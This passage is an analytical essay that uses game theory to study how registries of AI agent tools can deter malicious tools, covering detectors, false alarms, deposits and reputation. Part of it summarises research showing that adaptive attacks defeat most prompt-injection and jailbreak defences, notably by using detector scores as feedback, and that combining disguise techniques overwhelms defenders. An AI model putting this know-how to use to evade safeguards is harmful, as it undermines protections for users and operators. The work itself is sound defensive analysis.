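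Korzhyk and colleagues prove that every Stackelberg strategy for the defender is also a Nash strategy if the attacker attacks only one target and any resource that can cover a group of targets can also cover any smaller selection from that group. They call the second condition "subsets of schedules are schedules". When both conditions hold, the defender can compute its best policy for an attacker who observes the defender's policy and still be playing an equilibrium strategy against one who doesn't.

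The proof uses the fact that the defender's Nash strategies in these games are exactly those that minimise the attacker's best available payoff. If a Stackelberg strategy left the attacker with more than this minimum, the defender could cover all of the attacker's best targets slightly more without making any other target more attractive than them. The attacker would still choose from the same targets and the defender would do better, so the original strategy wasn't optimal. The proof needs the condition on subsets because the defender has to be able to adjust the coverage of one target without changing that of another.

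With a fixed budget, each side's behaviour again depends largely on the other's payoffs. Korzhyk and colleagues show that, when one resource covers one target and the equilibrium is unique, the attacker's probability of choosing a target is inversely proportional to how much the defender would save by covering it during an attack. Suppose inspection would save $200 on a malicious payment tool and $50 on a malicious search tool. If attackers find both worth attacking, they choose the search tool four times as often.

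Air marshal scheduling fails the condition on subsets, because a marshal has to fly a complete tour. A registry probably meets it, since a reviewer can usually inspect fewer tools than planned. The condition that the attacker has only one target is more doubtful, because an attacker who can generate tools for a few cents can submit them to every category at once.

Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with three targets, one defensive resource and two simultaneous attacks. If the first target is attacked, the defender loses 11 if it is uncovered and 10 if it is covered. For each of the other two, the defender loses 3 if it is uncovered and nothing if it is covered. A defender who can commit puts two-thirds of its coverage on the first target to keep attackers away from it, and loses 5 in total. Without commitment, coverage can't influence where the attacker goes. Covering the first target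 would then reduce the loss there by only 1, so the defender leaves it uncovered and loses 12.5 in total.

They also generated 1,000 random games with ten targets for each of many settings. With one attack, fewer than 6% of games had a Stackelberg strategy that wasn't a Nash strategy, even when the condition on subsets failed. Such games were much more common with two or three attacks. A registry that faces attackers with many tools therefore needs to find out whether they can observe its policy.

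### Choosing at random between detectors

A registry also has to choose which scanner to use. The scanner from the first section catches 90% of harmful tools whose descriptions reveal the harm and 20% of those that hide it in code. Suppose a second scanner catches 30% of the first kind and 80% of the second, and the registry can run only one scanner on each tool. If it always runs the same one, attackers will use the method that scanner misses more often, so the registry will catch 20% of harmful tools with the first scanner or 30% with the second. If it instead runs the first scanner on a random 42% of tools and the second on the rest, it will catch about 55% whichever method attackers choose.

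The idea of randomising over detectors in this way comes from the antivirus study by MacQueen and colleagues. In their model, the attacker gains the value of the targeted vulnerability if the attack escapes detection, and the defender loses the same value. The model also subtracts an amount from the attacker's payoff for attacking, whether or not the attack is detected, and gives the defender a penalty that rises with the false-alarm rate of the tools it runs.

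MacQueen and colleagues estimated detection rates from a VirusTotal dataset of over 30,000 malware samples, of which only 3,515 were labelled with the vulnerability they exploited. They took values and attack costs from scores in the US National Vulnerability Database. The table compares the defender's loss under the best fixed set, chosen with an adaptive attacker in mind, and under the best random mixture. Losses are in model scores, not money.

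| Tools run at once | Loss with best fixed set | Loss with best random mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.53 | 2.34 |
| 2 | 2.60 | 2.27 |
| 3 | 2.60 | 2.27 |
| 4 | 2.59 | 2.27 |

Running one tool at a time, chosen at random from six, did better than running the best fixed set of four. Increasing the budget beyond two tools brought almost no further gain.

The random mixture's win is unsurprising, because a fixed set is just a mixture that gives one set a probability of 1, and an optimiser working from the same payoffs can't do worse with more choices. The size of the gain is more informative, but it depends on the estimates, and one of these looks wrong. MacQueen and colleagues treat a high exploitability score as a high cost to the attacker, but in the standard scoring system a higher score means that a vulnerability is easier to exploit. Random choice still came out ahead when they set attack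 costs to zero.

The model assumes that the attacker always attacks something. It excludes settings in which attacks would cost more than they earn, because nobody would attack in them. A registry can therefore use the model to choose which detectors to mix, but it needs the inspection game to work out how often to use them and whether they will deter anyone.

### What false alarms do to the result

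Detectors also flag some honest tools. Suppose a registry scans 10,000 tools, of which 1% are malicious, with a detector that catches 95% of malicious tools and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. It flags 95 of the 100 malicious tools and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only 16% of the flagged tools are malicious, because honest tools are so much more common.

If each missed attack costs $200, removing every flagged tool prevents $19,000 of losses. This is worth doing only if wrongly removing an honest tool costs less than about $38. A second check with the same error rates would leave about 90 true alarms and 25 false ones only if the two detectors err independently. MacQueen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 16 of the VirusTotal tools were highly related and six of these gave nearly identical labels for 98% of the data.

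Successful deterrence makes the problem worse because it leaves fewer malicious tools to find. If a registry's commitment deterred every attacker, all of its alarms would be false. Anyone who judged the inspections by the number of attacks caught would conclude that the inspections were useless and might cancel them.

False alarms also change the equilibrium. If a detector flags a share f of the honest tools it inspects, and each false alarm costs the registry B (in handling the developer's appeal, for example), the registry is indifferent when

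a = (k + fB) / (dL + fB)

If B = $20 and we use the combined rates of the six scanners in the previous section (d = 0.92 for Trojan tools, f = 0.66), with the other numbers unchanged, the attack rate is 9.2%. With no false alarms, it would be 2.7%. False alarms make inspections more expensive, so attacks have to be more common before inspecting is worth the cost.

Another option, used by Lin and colleagues, is to let the defender use any combination of sensors that keeps the chance of at least one false alarm below a cap. The cap quickly rules out large combinations, since ten independent scanners that each flag 5% of benign tools would together flag about 40% of them.

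False alarms also hurt honest developers, and *Inspector Leadership* (2009), a book chapter on inspection games, points out that avoiding them is in both players' interest. If a false alarm costs an honest developer $50 in lost income, honesty pays less, so the registry has to inspect more often to prevent an attack from being the better choice. With the six scanners, the equilibrium inspection rate rises from 65% to 86%.

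## What does equilibrium look like when malicious tools are hard to detect?

The equilibrium in the previous section relied on a detector that catches 90% of malicious tools. If the detector is weak enough, that equilibrium disappears, because attacking is worthwhile even when the registry inspects every tool. Users then have to decide for themselves which tools to trust, relying on tool descriptions that are sometimes written by attackers.

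### The threshold below which inspection cannot deter

A registry can't do more than inspect every tool. If it does, the developer's expected payoff from attacking is V − c − d(V + F), so inspection can deter attacks only if

d ≥ (V − c) / (V + F)

With V = $100, c = $10 and F = $50, the threshold is 90/150, or 0.6.

When the detection rate d is just above 0.6, the mixed equilibrium still holds and the registry's cost is k / d, or about $8 per submission. Just below 0.6, every willing developer attacks whatever the registry does. If all developers are willing, the registry inspects every tool at $5 each and loses $200 on each of the 40% of attacks it misses. Its total cost is then $85 per submission, about ten times what it was just above 0.6.

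The jump is smaller if most developers would never attack. If 10% would, the cost rises from about $8 to $13. If only 4% would, there is no jump, because a registry that has made no public commitment wouldn't inspect in either case. Commitment doesn't help below the threshold, since no inspection rate the registry could announce would make attacking unprofitable.

The threshold depends heavily on the attacker's circumstances:

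| Attacker's gain (V) | Cost of a tool (c) | Penalty (F) | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $10 | $200 | 0.30 |
| $100 | $10 | $50 | 0.60 |
| $100 | $1 | $50 | 0.66 |
| $100 | $10 | $0 | 0.90 |
| $1,000 | $10 | $50 | 0.94 |
| $100 | $1 | $0 | 0.99 |

The last row describes an attacker who uses anonymous accounts and cheap tools. With no penalty, the threshold is 1 − c/V because the attacker can keep trying. If the detector catches 95% of malicious tools and each attempt costs $1, the attacker needs 20 attempts on average to get one tool through, and so spends $20 to earn $100.

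False alarms also raise the required detection rate, because they make honesty less attractive. If an inspection flags a share f of honest tools and each false alarm costs the developer H, the required rate becomes (V − c + fH) / (V + F). With H = $50 and the 66% false-alarm rate of the six combined scanners discussed earlier, it rises from 0.6 to 0.82.

### When honest and malicious developers send the same message

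The inspection game leaves out the user, who sees a tool's listing without knowing whether its developer is honest or malicious. Zhu (2025), in *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI*, points out that games in which every player knows the others' payoffs are unsuited to modelling deception. Modelling deception requires a game of incomplete information, such as a signalling game, in which a sender knows its own type and sends a message, and a receiver sees the message but not the type before acting. Here the sender is the developer, the message is the tool's description, and the receiver is the user, who decides whether to install the tool.

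In a separating equilibrium the two types send different messages, so the receiver can tell them apart. In a pooling equilibrium both types send the same messages with the same probabilities, so the receiver learns nothing from them. Tool descriptions tend towards pooling because a malicious developer can copy an honest description for free and would get no installations by telling the truth.

A user in a pooling equilibrium can only go by how common malicious tools are. Suppose a good tool is worth $10 to the user and a malicious one costs $90. If a share s of tools is malicious, installing one is worth on average

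10(1 − s) − 90s = 10 − 100s

This reaches zero when 10% of tools are malicious. Above that share, the user's best choice is to install nothing, even if almost 90% of tools are harmless.

If nobody inspects tools and there are enough willing attackers, the malicious share settles at 10%. Attackers have no reason to push it much higher, because users would stop installing and a tool that nobody installs earns nothing. At 10%, users are indifferent between installing and not installing, and they install just often enough for an attacker to break even. With V = $100, that is 10% of the time if a malicious tool costs $10 to build, and 1% of the time if it costs $1. Honest developers lose 90% of their installations in the first case and 99% in the second. Cheaper malicious tools therefore mainly hurt honest developers, since users on average gain nothing from the marketplace in either case.

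### What an imperfect detector changes

Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, add a detector to the signalling game. The detector is more likely to raise an alarm if the message is deceptive than if it is honest. The receiver sees the message and whether the detector raised an alarm, updates its belief about the sender by Bayes' rule, and acts.

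The game has no separating equilibrium, because the sender always gains from misleading the receiver. When one type of sender is overwhelmingly common, the receiver ignores both the message and the alarm, and pooling survives. When the types are more evenly mixed, the receiver believes a message unless it raises an alarm. One type of sender then gains by switching messages, so pooling breaks down. The result is a partially separating equilibrium, in which the types send the messages with different probabilities and the receiver can partly infer the sender's type.

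Pawlick and colleagues illustrate this with a detector that catches 90% of deceptive messages and wrongly flags 30% of honest ones. With their payoffs, the receiver ignores the detector if one of the two types makes up less than about 9% or more than about 83% of senders. Pooling is impossible when that share is between about 19% and 67%. From about 9% to 19%, and from about 67% to 83%, pooling is possible on only one of the two messages. A better detector widens the range in which pooling is impossible.

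The same reasoning gives two limits on the share of tools that are malicious for the user with $10 to gain and $90 to lose. The user should install even a flagged tool if the share is below the lower limit, and refuse even a tool that has passed the detector if it is above the upper one. The last two rows use the MalTool study's results for Trojan tools.

| Detector | Malicious tools caught | Honest tools flagged | Ignore alarms if malicious share is below | Install nothing if malicious share is above |
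|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 10% |
| Hypothetical good scanner | 95% | 5% | 0.6% | 68% |
| Six scanners combined | 92% | 66% | 7.4% | 32% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 37% | 1% | 0.3% | 15% |

A good scanner can keep a marketplace usable even when most of its tools are malicious. But a scanner that misses 63% of Trojans, even if it rarely raises a false alarm, increases the share of malicious tools at which the marketplace collapses only from 10% to 15%.

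The earlier survey confirmed 0.16% of skills as malicious, which is below all three limits in the fourth column, so a user with these stakes would do best to ignore every alarm. Real stakes can be much higher. At a 0.16% share and with no detector, installing stops being worthwhile once the harm from a malicious tool is about 625 times the benefit of a good one. The ratio could easily be higher than that for an agent that can make payments for a company.

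Pawlick and colleagues also found, in numerical experiments, that deceptive senders sometimes benefit from a more accurate detector. The same can happen in the tool market. With $1 tools, no penalty and no detector, attackers break even on average because users install so little. If the 95% scanner leads users to trust everything that passes it, an attacker earns $5 per attempt and pays $1. The attack is profitable because 0.95 is still below the threshold of 0.99.

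One of the model's theorems doesn't carry over to tool registries so easily. Outside the range where the receiver ignores alarms, if the receiver's two possible mistakes are equally harmful, detectors tuned to catch more deception lead senders to tell the truth at least half the time. Detectors tuned to avoid false alarms have the opposite effect. But in the model both types of sender want to mislead the receiver, whereas an honest tool developer wants users to believe the description. A malicious developer also has nothing to gain from a truthful description, however good the detector is. In a registry, better detection instead works by changing users' choices and deterring attackers from taking part.

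### Advertised ability as a market for lemons

Some honest developers will leave if they earn no more than impostors. George Akerlof described this process in 1970 using the market for used cars. Buyers who can't recognise a bad car (a "lemon") offer a price based on average quality. Owners of good cars withdraw because that price is too low, so the average quality falls and buyers offer even less.

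Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, applies the argument to agents that delegate work to other agents. Current protocols let a provider list a skill but have no field for how often it performs that skill correctly. A provider that spends money on reliability therefore looks the same to callers as one that doesn't, and has no reason to keep spending. Mittal concludes that the only stable outcome is a pooling equilibrium with little trust. Errors also compound in chains of agents, since three agents that are each right 85% of the time are all right only 61% of the time.

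Mittal proposes three remedies from economics: claims linked to reproducible evidence, tests before delegation, and a reputation that expires when the provider changes the model behind the service. Together they make false claims costly to maintain. If that cost exceeds the provider's gain from the claim, honest advertising becomes a best response and a separating equilibrium exists.

Mittal's argument is conceptual, with no new measurements. It also concerns providers that perform worse than they claim, whereas a malicious tool may do its advertised job well. A caller can expose an incompetent agent by giving it a task whose answer is already known, but a Trojan that converts invoices perfectly would pass that test. To separate malicious developers from honest ones, a test has to examine what else the tool does, and this is the behaviour that is hard to detect in the first place.

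### How many tools are malicious, and how many do detectors catch?

Estimates of the malicious share fall on both sides of the 10% collapse point. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026) cites reports that up to 47% of the skills on ClawHub, a large skill marketplace, show malicious behaviour or security issues. The 0.16% figure covers only confirmed cases. *Context Matters* (2026) notes that a high flagged share could reflect either many malicious skills or many false alarms.

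The largest audit of popular skills illustrates how hard detection is. In *SkillProbe*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) used language-model agents to examine the 2,500 most-downloaded skills on ClawHub. The system first looks for malicious code and risky dependencies, then compares the abilities declared in the documentation with those in the code, and finally looks for skills that could be dangerous in combination. It approved 9.9% of the skills with no findings and 59.8% with minor ones. It marked the other 30.4% "conditional", meaning they had discrepancies that may need manual review. The claim that over 90% of popular skills failed rigorous auditing counts every skill with a minor finding as a failure.

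The verdict also depends on which model does the audit. Guo and colleagues ran eight language models on the same 20 skills, and the share marked conditional ranged from 5% to 45%. The model they chose for the large audit marked 10% of those 20, so a stricter model might have produced a much higher figure for all 2,500. The study has no set of skills known to be malicious, so it can't be used to calculate a detection rate.

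The study by Guo and colleagues does provide some evidence about signals. The conditional share stayed between roughly 20% and 35% from the most to the least downloaded skills in the sample, so within this group users could infer little from a high download count about what the audit would find. The study also reports that all 499 skills with a confirmed risk form one connected network. This is weaker evidence of danger than it sounds, because the study linked any two skills that shared a type of risk.

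Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, did use tools with known labels. They made a malicious variant of each of eight honest MCP-style tools, keeping the description and visible function unchanged. Their system collects evidence in four stages, examining a tool's description, the system calls it makes, its effects when run with simulated services, and its source code. It then applies logical rules to decide whether to admit the tool. A simpler version adds up risk scores instead.

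The last column below is calculated rather than measured. It uses the earlier formula for the equilibrium attack rate in the inspection game, with k = $5, L = $200 and a cost to the registry of $20 per false alarm.

| Evidence and method | Malicious tools rejected | Honest tools rejected | Equilibrium attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description, rules | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 12.7% |
| Adding system calls, rules | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4.0% |
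| Adding observed effects, rules | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 3.3% |
| Adding source code, rules | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 5.6% |
| Adding source code, risk scores | 8 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8.2% |

The method that catches every malicious tool does worse in the game than one that catches three-quarters of them, because it also raises false alarms. The rules rejected an honest administrative tool because its source code revealed powerful features such as screen capture.

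Every row is above the 0.6 threshold of the running example, but the sample is far too small to rely on. Six detections in eight are compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 97%. In the second and third rows, the rules also restrict all eight honest tools, though the table counts them as admitted.

Detection results from synthetic tools are probably too optimistic. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) argues that synthetic benchmarks understate how hard real skills are to classify. According to *MalSkills* (2026), the malicious part of a skill often extends beyond its scripts, and static scanners can miss behaviour that an attacker has rewritten, routed through a harmless-looking outside service or split between several files.

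The malicious share can also change. *Do Not Mention This to the User* attributes 54.1% of the malicious activity it observed to one actor, so a few more attackers of that size could raise the share quickly. The marketplaces removed all 157 confirmed malicious skills after the researchers reported them. Removal shortens the time a tool can earn money, which lowers V and therefore the detection rate needed for deterrence.

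### Detection rates against attackers who adapt

In the threshold formula, d is the detection rate for the tools that attackers submit, which can be much lower than the rate measured on old attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference for 12 published defences against jailbreaks (attempts by users to get forbidden answers) and prompt injections.

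The automated attacks generate text, try it against the defended system, score the outcome and use the score to write better versions. More than 500 people also attacked the defences in a competition. In the original evaluations, attacks on most of the defences had success rates near zero, but most of the defences now failed more than 90% of the time.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attack |
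|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on example attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Separate detectors | Above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

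For comparison, fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two defences, and the reported success rate against MetaSecAlign was 2%. On a selected subset of the tests, the search program succeeded in 69% of cases, and the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

The detectors are the closest match to a registry's scanner. The search program received each detector's verdict and confidence score, and could use the score to tell whether a change was helping. A registry that shows developers detailed scan results gives attackers the same help. Many of the successful injections looked like ordinary office instructions, so a detector could flag them only by also flagging many more harmless texts. Combining several detectors did not stop the attacks.

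A 71% success rate implies a detection rate of at most about 0.29, less than half the rate required for deterrence in the running example. At that detection rate, the penalty would have to rise from $50 to about $210 to deter attackers. At a detection rate of 0.1, it would have to be $800.

That calculation keeps the cost of an attack at $10, but searching for a way past the detector also costs money. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. Deterrence also depends on how much it costs to break the defence. If a search cost $95 and the resulting tool earned $100 when undetected, even a detector that caught only 10% of such tools would make the attack unprofitable. But the attacker may be able to spread the search cost by reusing one successful method in many tools. The experiments covered injected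 text and jailbreaks rather than malicious code, so they don't provide a detection rate for code scanners.

### What the impossibility results leave open

Fred Cohen proved in the 1980s that no program can correctly decide, for every other program, whether it is a virus, so no virus detector can reach d = 1 across all programs without false alarms. If a perfect detector existed, someone could write a program that runs the detector on itself and spreads only if the detector calls it harmless, which would make either answer wrong.

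*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) extends this kind of argument to guardrails that stand between an agent and the computer it controls. It calls a guardrail sound if it blocks every dangerous program and complete if it blocks only dangerous ones. When danger is a non-trivial property of what programs do, no algorithm can be both, because such a guardrail would solve a problem that mathematicians have proved unsolvable. A finite blacklist can't even be sound, because there are infinitely many dangerous programs.

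Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) extends the theorem to AI systems and argues that this limits how robust a set of guardrails can be.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) shows that, for a model that can produce any output, a guard can block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some procedure can always determine in finite time whether an output is permitted. If the policy is undecidable, any guard that blocks every forbidden output also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

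The theorems concern perfect classification of every possible program, so they don't prevent a registry from passing a detection threshold below 100%. Deterrence in the running example needs a 60% detection rate on the programs that attackers submit. A registry that accepts false alarms can also block every dangerous program, in the extreme case by blocking everything. Or it can accept only tools written in a restricted form whose relevant behaviour is decidable. For example, it can check whether a tool has permission to use the network, even when it can't determine whether the tool will ever misuse it.

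The theorems rule out a scanner that permanently ends the contest between attackers and defenders. However much a registry improves a general-purpose scanner, the scanner will pass some malicious programs or reject some harmless ones, and attackers can search for malicious programs that pass. How hard these are to find is an empirical question.

### When attacks outnumber the defender's capacity

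Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills*, study that search as a game about jailbreak prompts. A "skill" in their paper is a technique for disguising a request, such as role-play or metaphor, and is unrelated to installable Agent Skills. The attacker hides a harmful goal by combining several techniques. The defender divides a limited amount of effort among pairs, each consisting of one goal and one combination of techniques, and one unit of effort blocks one pair completely.

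The attacker always uses the combination that the defender covers least, so the defender has to cover all the combinations for a goal equally. The best it can do is to spend its whole budget on the most common goal. If p is the probability of that goal, the attacker's success rate at equilibrium is

1 − p × (budget / number of combinations)

Suppose there are 20 equally likely goals and 20 techniques, and the defender can fully cover ten goal-technique pairs. With one technique per prompt, the attacker succeeds 97.5% of the time. Two techniques can be combined in 190 ways, which raises the success rate to 99.7%, and three can be combined in 1,140 ways, which raises it to 99.96%. The defender can't keep up by adding capacity, because the number of combinations grows much faster than capacity realistically can.

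This result assumes that effort against one combination gives no protection against another. Wu and colleagues present this as a conservative case, and real defences probably do better. For example, a monitor that blocks access to a credentials file works however the attacker disguises the request. They also acknowledge that combining more techniques can make the answer less useful to the attacker.

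The defender can lower the attacker's success rate by deception. It pretends to be weak against one combination, for instance by accepting the request and returning a harmless, uninformative answer. The attacker concentrates on this apparent weakness, so the defender can concentrate its effort there too. The defender then needs one unit per goal instead of one per combination. In the example, ten units cover ten of the 20 goals, and the attacker's success rate falls to 50% however many techniques there are. Wu and colleagues prove that using this method never leaves the defender worse off, provided that the deception works.

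The deception is a signal that the other side can test. Pawlick and colleagues apply their model to a defender who disguises a honeypot (a decoy computer) as a real system and an attacker who sometimes detects the disguise. Someone who publishes malicious tools may be harder to fool than someone who writes jailbreaks, because they can check whether stolen passwords work. A registry could run a suspicious tool in a decoy environment with fake passwords, but an attacker who tried them would soon learn they were fake.

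The model also covers prompts rather than tools and treats the game as zero-sum. Its attackers always attack because an attempt takes no resources and carries no penalty. Its defender loses nothing by refusing an honest request. The comparison between combinations and capacity is a good reason to doubt that a registry can list every form of attack in advance, but the percentages don't apply to a marketplace where attackers have something to lose and honest developers can leave.

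## What else can a defender do to make attacks unprofitable?

A registry with a weak scanner can still try to deter attackers by lowering their gain V, or by raising the cost c of a tool or the penalty F. Suppose its scanner catches only 30% of malicious tools and the other numbers in the running example still hold (V = $100, c = $10, F = $50). Even if the registry inspects every tool, an attack earns $45 on average. That profit disappears if c rises to $55, F rises to $200, or V falls to about $36.

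Lowering V works especially well because the attacker still has to pay for the tool. If V falls from $100 to $20, the required detection rate drops from 0.6 to 0.14. If V falls below c, nobody attacks even without a scanner. Raising c is harder, since automation has cut the cost of generating a tool to a few cents. A listing fee would raise c, but one high enough to deter attackers would also drive away honest developers who publish free tools. A penalty is more selective because, in principle, only attackers pay it.

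### Deposits

A registry can create a penalty by holding a deposit that the developer loses if the tool turns out to be malicious. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes this for agents that take on high-consequence tasks. The agent pays a bond into escrow, and if an independent AI overseer finds that the agent acted maliciously or negligently, the money goes to the injured party or an insurance pool.

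If the registry inspects everything, the penalty that just removes the attacker's profit is

F = (V − c) / d − V

which is $200 when d = 0.3. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing markets of autonomous agents, divides the attacker's gain by the detection probability and by the share of the deposit that a caught agent forfeits. With the same numbers and full forfeiture, that gives $333. The amount is higher because the formula ignores c and in effect lets the attacker keep V even when caught, which is realistic if detection comes after the theft. *AgentCity* then recommends tripling the result, here to $1,000, because nobody knows the detection probability exactly.

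Large deposits exclude small developers. For one high-risk setting, *AgentCity* calculates a minimum deposit of $324,000, which it then triples. Tying up the untripled amount costs about $89 a day. The paper concludes that only participants who can raise money cheaply could afford the full deposits, and suggests that smaller ones pool their money. But pooling also spreads the penalty. If ten developers share a deposit equally, an attacker among them loses only a tenth of it, unless the pool can recover the rest from the attacker.

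False alarms are a bigger problem, because an honest developer can lose a deposit too. If the registry keeps the deposit for every flagged tool and the scanner flags a share f of honest tools, the deposit has to be at least (V(1 − d) − c) / (d − f). Three of the scanners that Hu and colleagues tested each caught 37% of Trojan tools but flagged different shares of honest repositories. With Cisco's scanner, which flagged 1%, a deposit of about $147 is enough. With AntGroup's, which flagged 36%, the deposit has to be several thousand dollars. With Tencent's, which flagged 38%, no deposit works, because honest developers would lose theirs slightly more often than attackers. A registry therefore needs stronger evidence than a scanner's flag before it keeps a deposit.

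It also matters who weighs that evidence. If the overseer is a language model that reads text written by the developer, the developer may be able to sway its verdict. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, studies a similar problem in paid advice, where advisers earn more or less depending on how an evaluator judges them. For payments that range from zero to the full stake, the analysis guarantees honest advice if

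stake × (margin − 2 × leakage) > outside gain

The margin is how much more an honest adviser earns than a dishonest one, per dollar at stake, when nobody can influence the evaluator. The leakage is how far the actual evaluator's verdicts can differ from those of an evaluator nobody can influence. The outside gain is what the adviser could earn elsewhere from a bad decision.

With a margin of 0.3 and a leakage of 0.1, each dollar at stake adds 10 cents of net incentive, so a stake above $1,000 outweighs an outside gain of $100. With a leakage of 0.2, the bracket is negative and no stake restores the guarantee. Della Penna gives a case in which raising the stake then only makes manipulation more profitable. Random audits are a better remedy. If a costlier evaluator that the adviser can't influence decides a random half of the cases, the leakage falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and a stake above $1,000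 is enough again. The adviser must not be able to predict or affect which cases are audited, or it will cheat in the others.

### Identity checks

A registry can also require developers to identify themselves, so that an attacker can be sued or shut out of the market. This works only if a new identity is expensive. The official MCP Registry checks GitHub accounts and web domains, which stops people from publishing under somebody else's name, but a banned attacker can open another account for free or buy another domain for a few dollars.

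Some registries check less. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes registries that don't verify who is registering a server. It also describes a registry that verifies remote servers but exempts any server marked as "local", a label attackers can apply to their own servers. *MCP-38* recommends that registries store a public key or certificate for every server and that clients check it before connecting. That makes impersonation harder but doesn't raise F for an attacker who publishes under a new name.

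Attackers can also steal an identity. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found valid GitHub access tokens on the registry mcp.so, where server maintainers had mistakenly pasted them into public configuration examples. Anyone who copied one could add malicious metadata to a trusted server, and the honest maintainer would face the penalty. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes a much stronger system, in which every agent, including those created by other agents, has a permanent cryptographic identity linked to its human or corporate owner. Even in that system, an attacker who stole a key could shift the blame to the key's owner.

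### Why reputation is a weak penalty

Losing a good reputation also penalises an attacker, though less if the attacker can build a new one quickly. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that earns more business as its record improves. At each point, the agent can keep working honestly, or steal part of what customers have entrusted to it and start again from a worse position.

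Suppose a good record earns an agent $10 a month and the agent could steal $100. If a new identity takes three months to earn as much as the old one, the agent loses about $30 in income by starting again, so theft is profitable. If it takes a year, the agent loses about $120, which is more than it could steal. A better reputation doesn't necessarily make the agent more trustworthy, because it brings in more business and so gives the agent more to steal. Gatta and colleagues also add a deposit that the agent forfeits for misconduct. The deposit makes theft less attractive, but it raises the cost of honest work and can lead honest agents to put less effort into quality.

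Some reputations are also easy to fake. ERC-8004 is a proposed Ethereum standard for registries that record agents' identities, reviews and independent checks of their work. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) measured the cost of moving an agent's review score across a trust threshold of 90. One review was typically enough, at a median cost of 5.5 cents on Ethereum itself and about a quarter of a cent on Base, a cheaper network. On Base, the median payment volume at stake was only about 70 cents, though that was 259 times the cost of the attack. The study therefore shows that manipulation is cheap, but not that attackers can make much from it.

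*AgentValve* (2026) directly limits the amount at stake by tying payments to how much capacity honest participants extend to an agent. A reputation score doesn't limit how much a buyer can lose when the buyer's software uses it to make payment decisions. Under *AgentValve*, an attacker can create any number of fake identities that vouch for one another, but they all share the capacity that honest participants granted. If that capacity is $20, V can't exceed $20.

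### Testing and repairing until every attack fails

V also depends on how long the attack lasts. A malicious tool that earns $10 a day is worth $100 to the attacker if it survives for ten days, but only $20 if the registry removes it after two. Speed is central to the model in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026). Majumdar and Chavan first ask whether a defender who keeps testing a system and fixing the flaws found will eventually stop every attack, and then how much of this work is worth paying for.

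The first result covers a fixed list of N possible attacks and a series of testing rounds. It needs three assumptions:

- Discovery. In every round, testing has at least a probability ε of finding each attack that still works, whatever happened in earlier rounds.
- Repair. The defender fixes every attack it finds before the next round.
- Retention. No later update undoes a repair.

A given attack then survives one round with probability at most 1 − ε, and t rounds with probability at most (1 − ε)^t. The chance that at least one of the N attacks survives can't exceed the sum of their individual chances, so

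P(any attack remains open after t rounds) ≤ N(1 − ε)^t

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero, so the defender eventually closes the whole list with probability 1. This doesn't contradict Vassilev's theorem, which concerns a fixed set of guardrails, whereas this defence keeps changing.

With 1,000 attacks and ε = 5%, the bound stays above 1, and so guarantees nothing, until round 135. It drops below 1% at round 225. Getting below 1% would take 360 rounds with a million attacks and the same ε, but 1,146 rounds with 1,000 attacks and ε = 1%. The waiting time therefore depends much more on the attacks that are hardest to find than on the length of the list.

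Repairs that each stop a whole family of attacks save far more time than repairs that each stop one attack. Suppose each round tests one attack chosen at random from the 1,000. If each repair stops only the attack tested, stopping them all takes about 7,500 rounds on average. If the attacks form 100 families of ten and each repair stops a whole family, it takes about 520. Repairs that sometimes fail slow the process but don't stop it, as long as the failures do no damage. A repair that works half the time has the same effect on the bound as halving ε.

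The discovery assumption fails if the defender's testing tapers off too quickly. Majumdar and Chavan show that the chance of finding an attack may fall over time, but the defender is guaranteed to find it eventually only if the chances add up to infinity. Suppose testing has a 10% chance of finding a particular attack in the first round and half the previous chance in every later round. The chances add up to only 20%, and the defender has about an 81% chance of never finding the attack. Reports of real incidents can supplement testing, but each report arrives after somebody has been harmed.

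The guarantee also weakens when the list of attacks grows, as it does when a model can read longer texts or an agent gets new tools. The defender still closes each attack eventually, but may never have all of them closed at once, and an attacker needs only one open attack. If ten new attacks appear every round and testing has a 5% chance of finding each open attack per round, the number of open attacks settles at around 200.

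Retention, the assumption that repairs last, may be the hardest to satisfy. Majumdar and Chavan cite evidence that further training can undo a model's safety training, and a developer can similarly undo a repair by updating a tool. They suggest keeping a growing collection of known attacks and harmless inputs, and accepting an update only if the defence still blocks every attack and no harmless input in the collection. Their prototype checks this for simple input filters, but passing the check doesn't show that the defence will block other attacks.

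### The race to find a vulnerability

The second part of the model is a Stackelberg game. The defender first decides how much to spend on finding vulnerabilities and on repairing the system after a successful attack. The attacker observes this and chooses how much effort, x, to put into searching for a vulnerability. If the defender finds it first, the opportunity disappears. If the attacker finds it first, the attacker profits until the defender repairs the system. The attacker's expected payoff is

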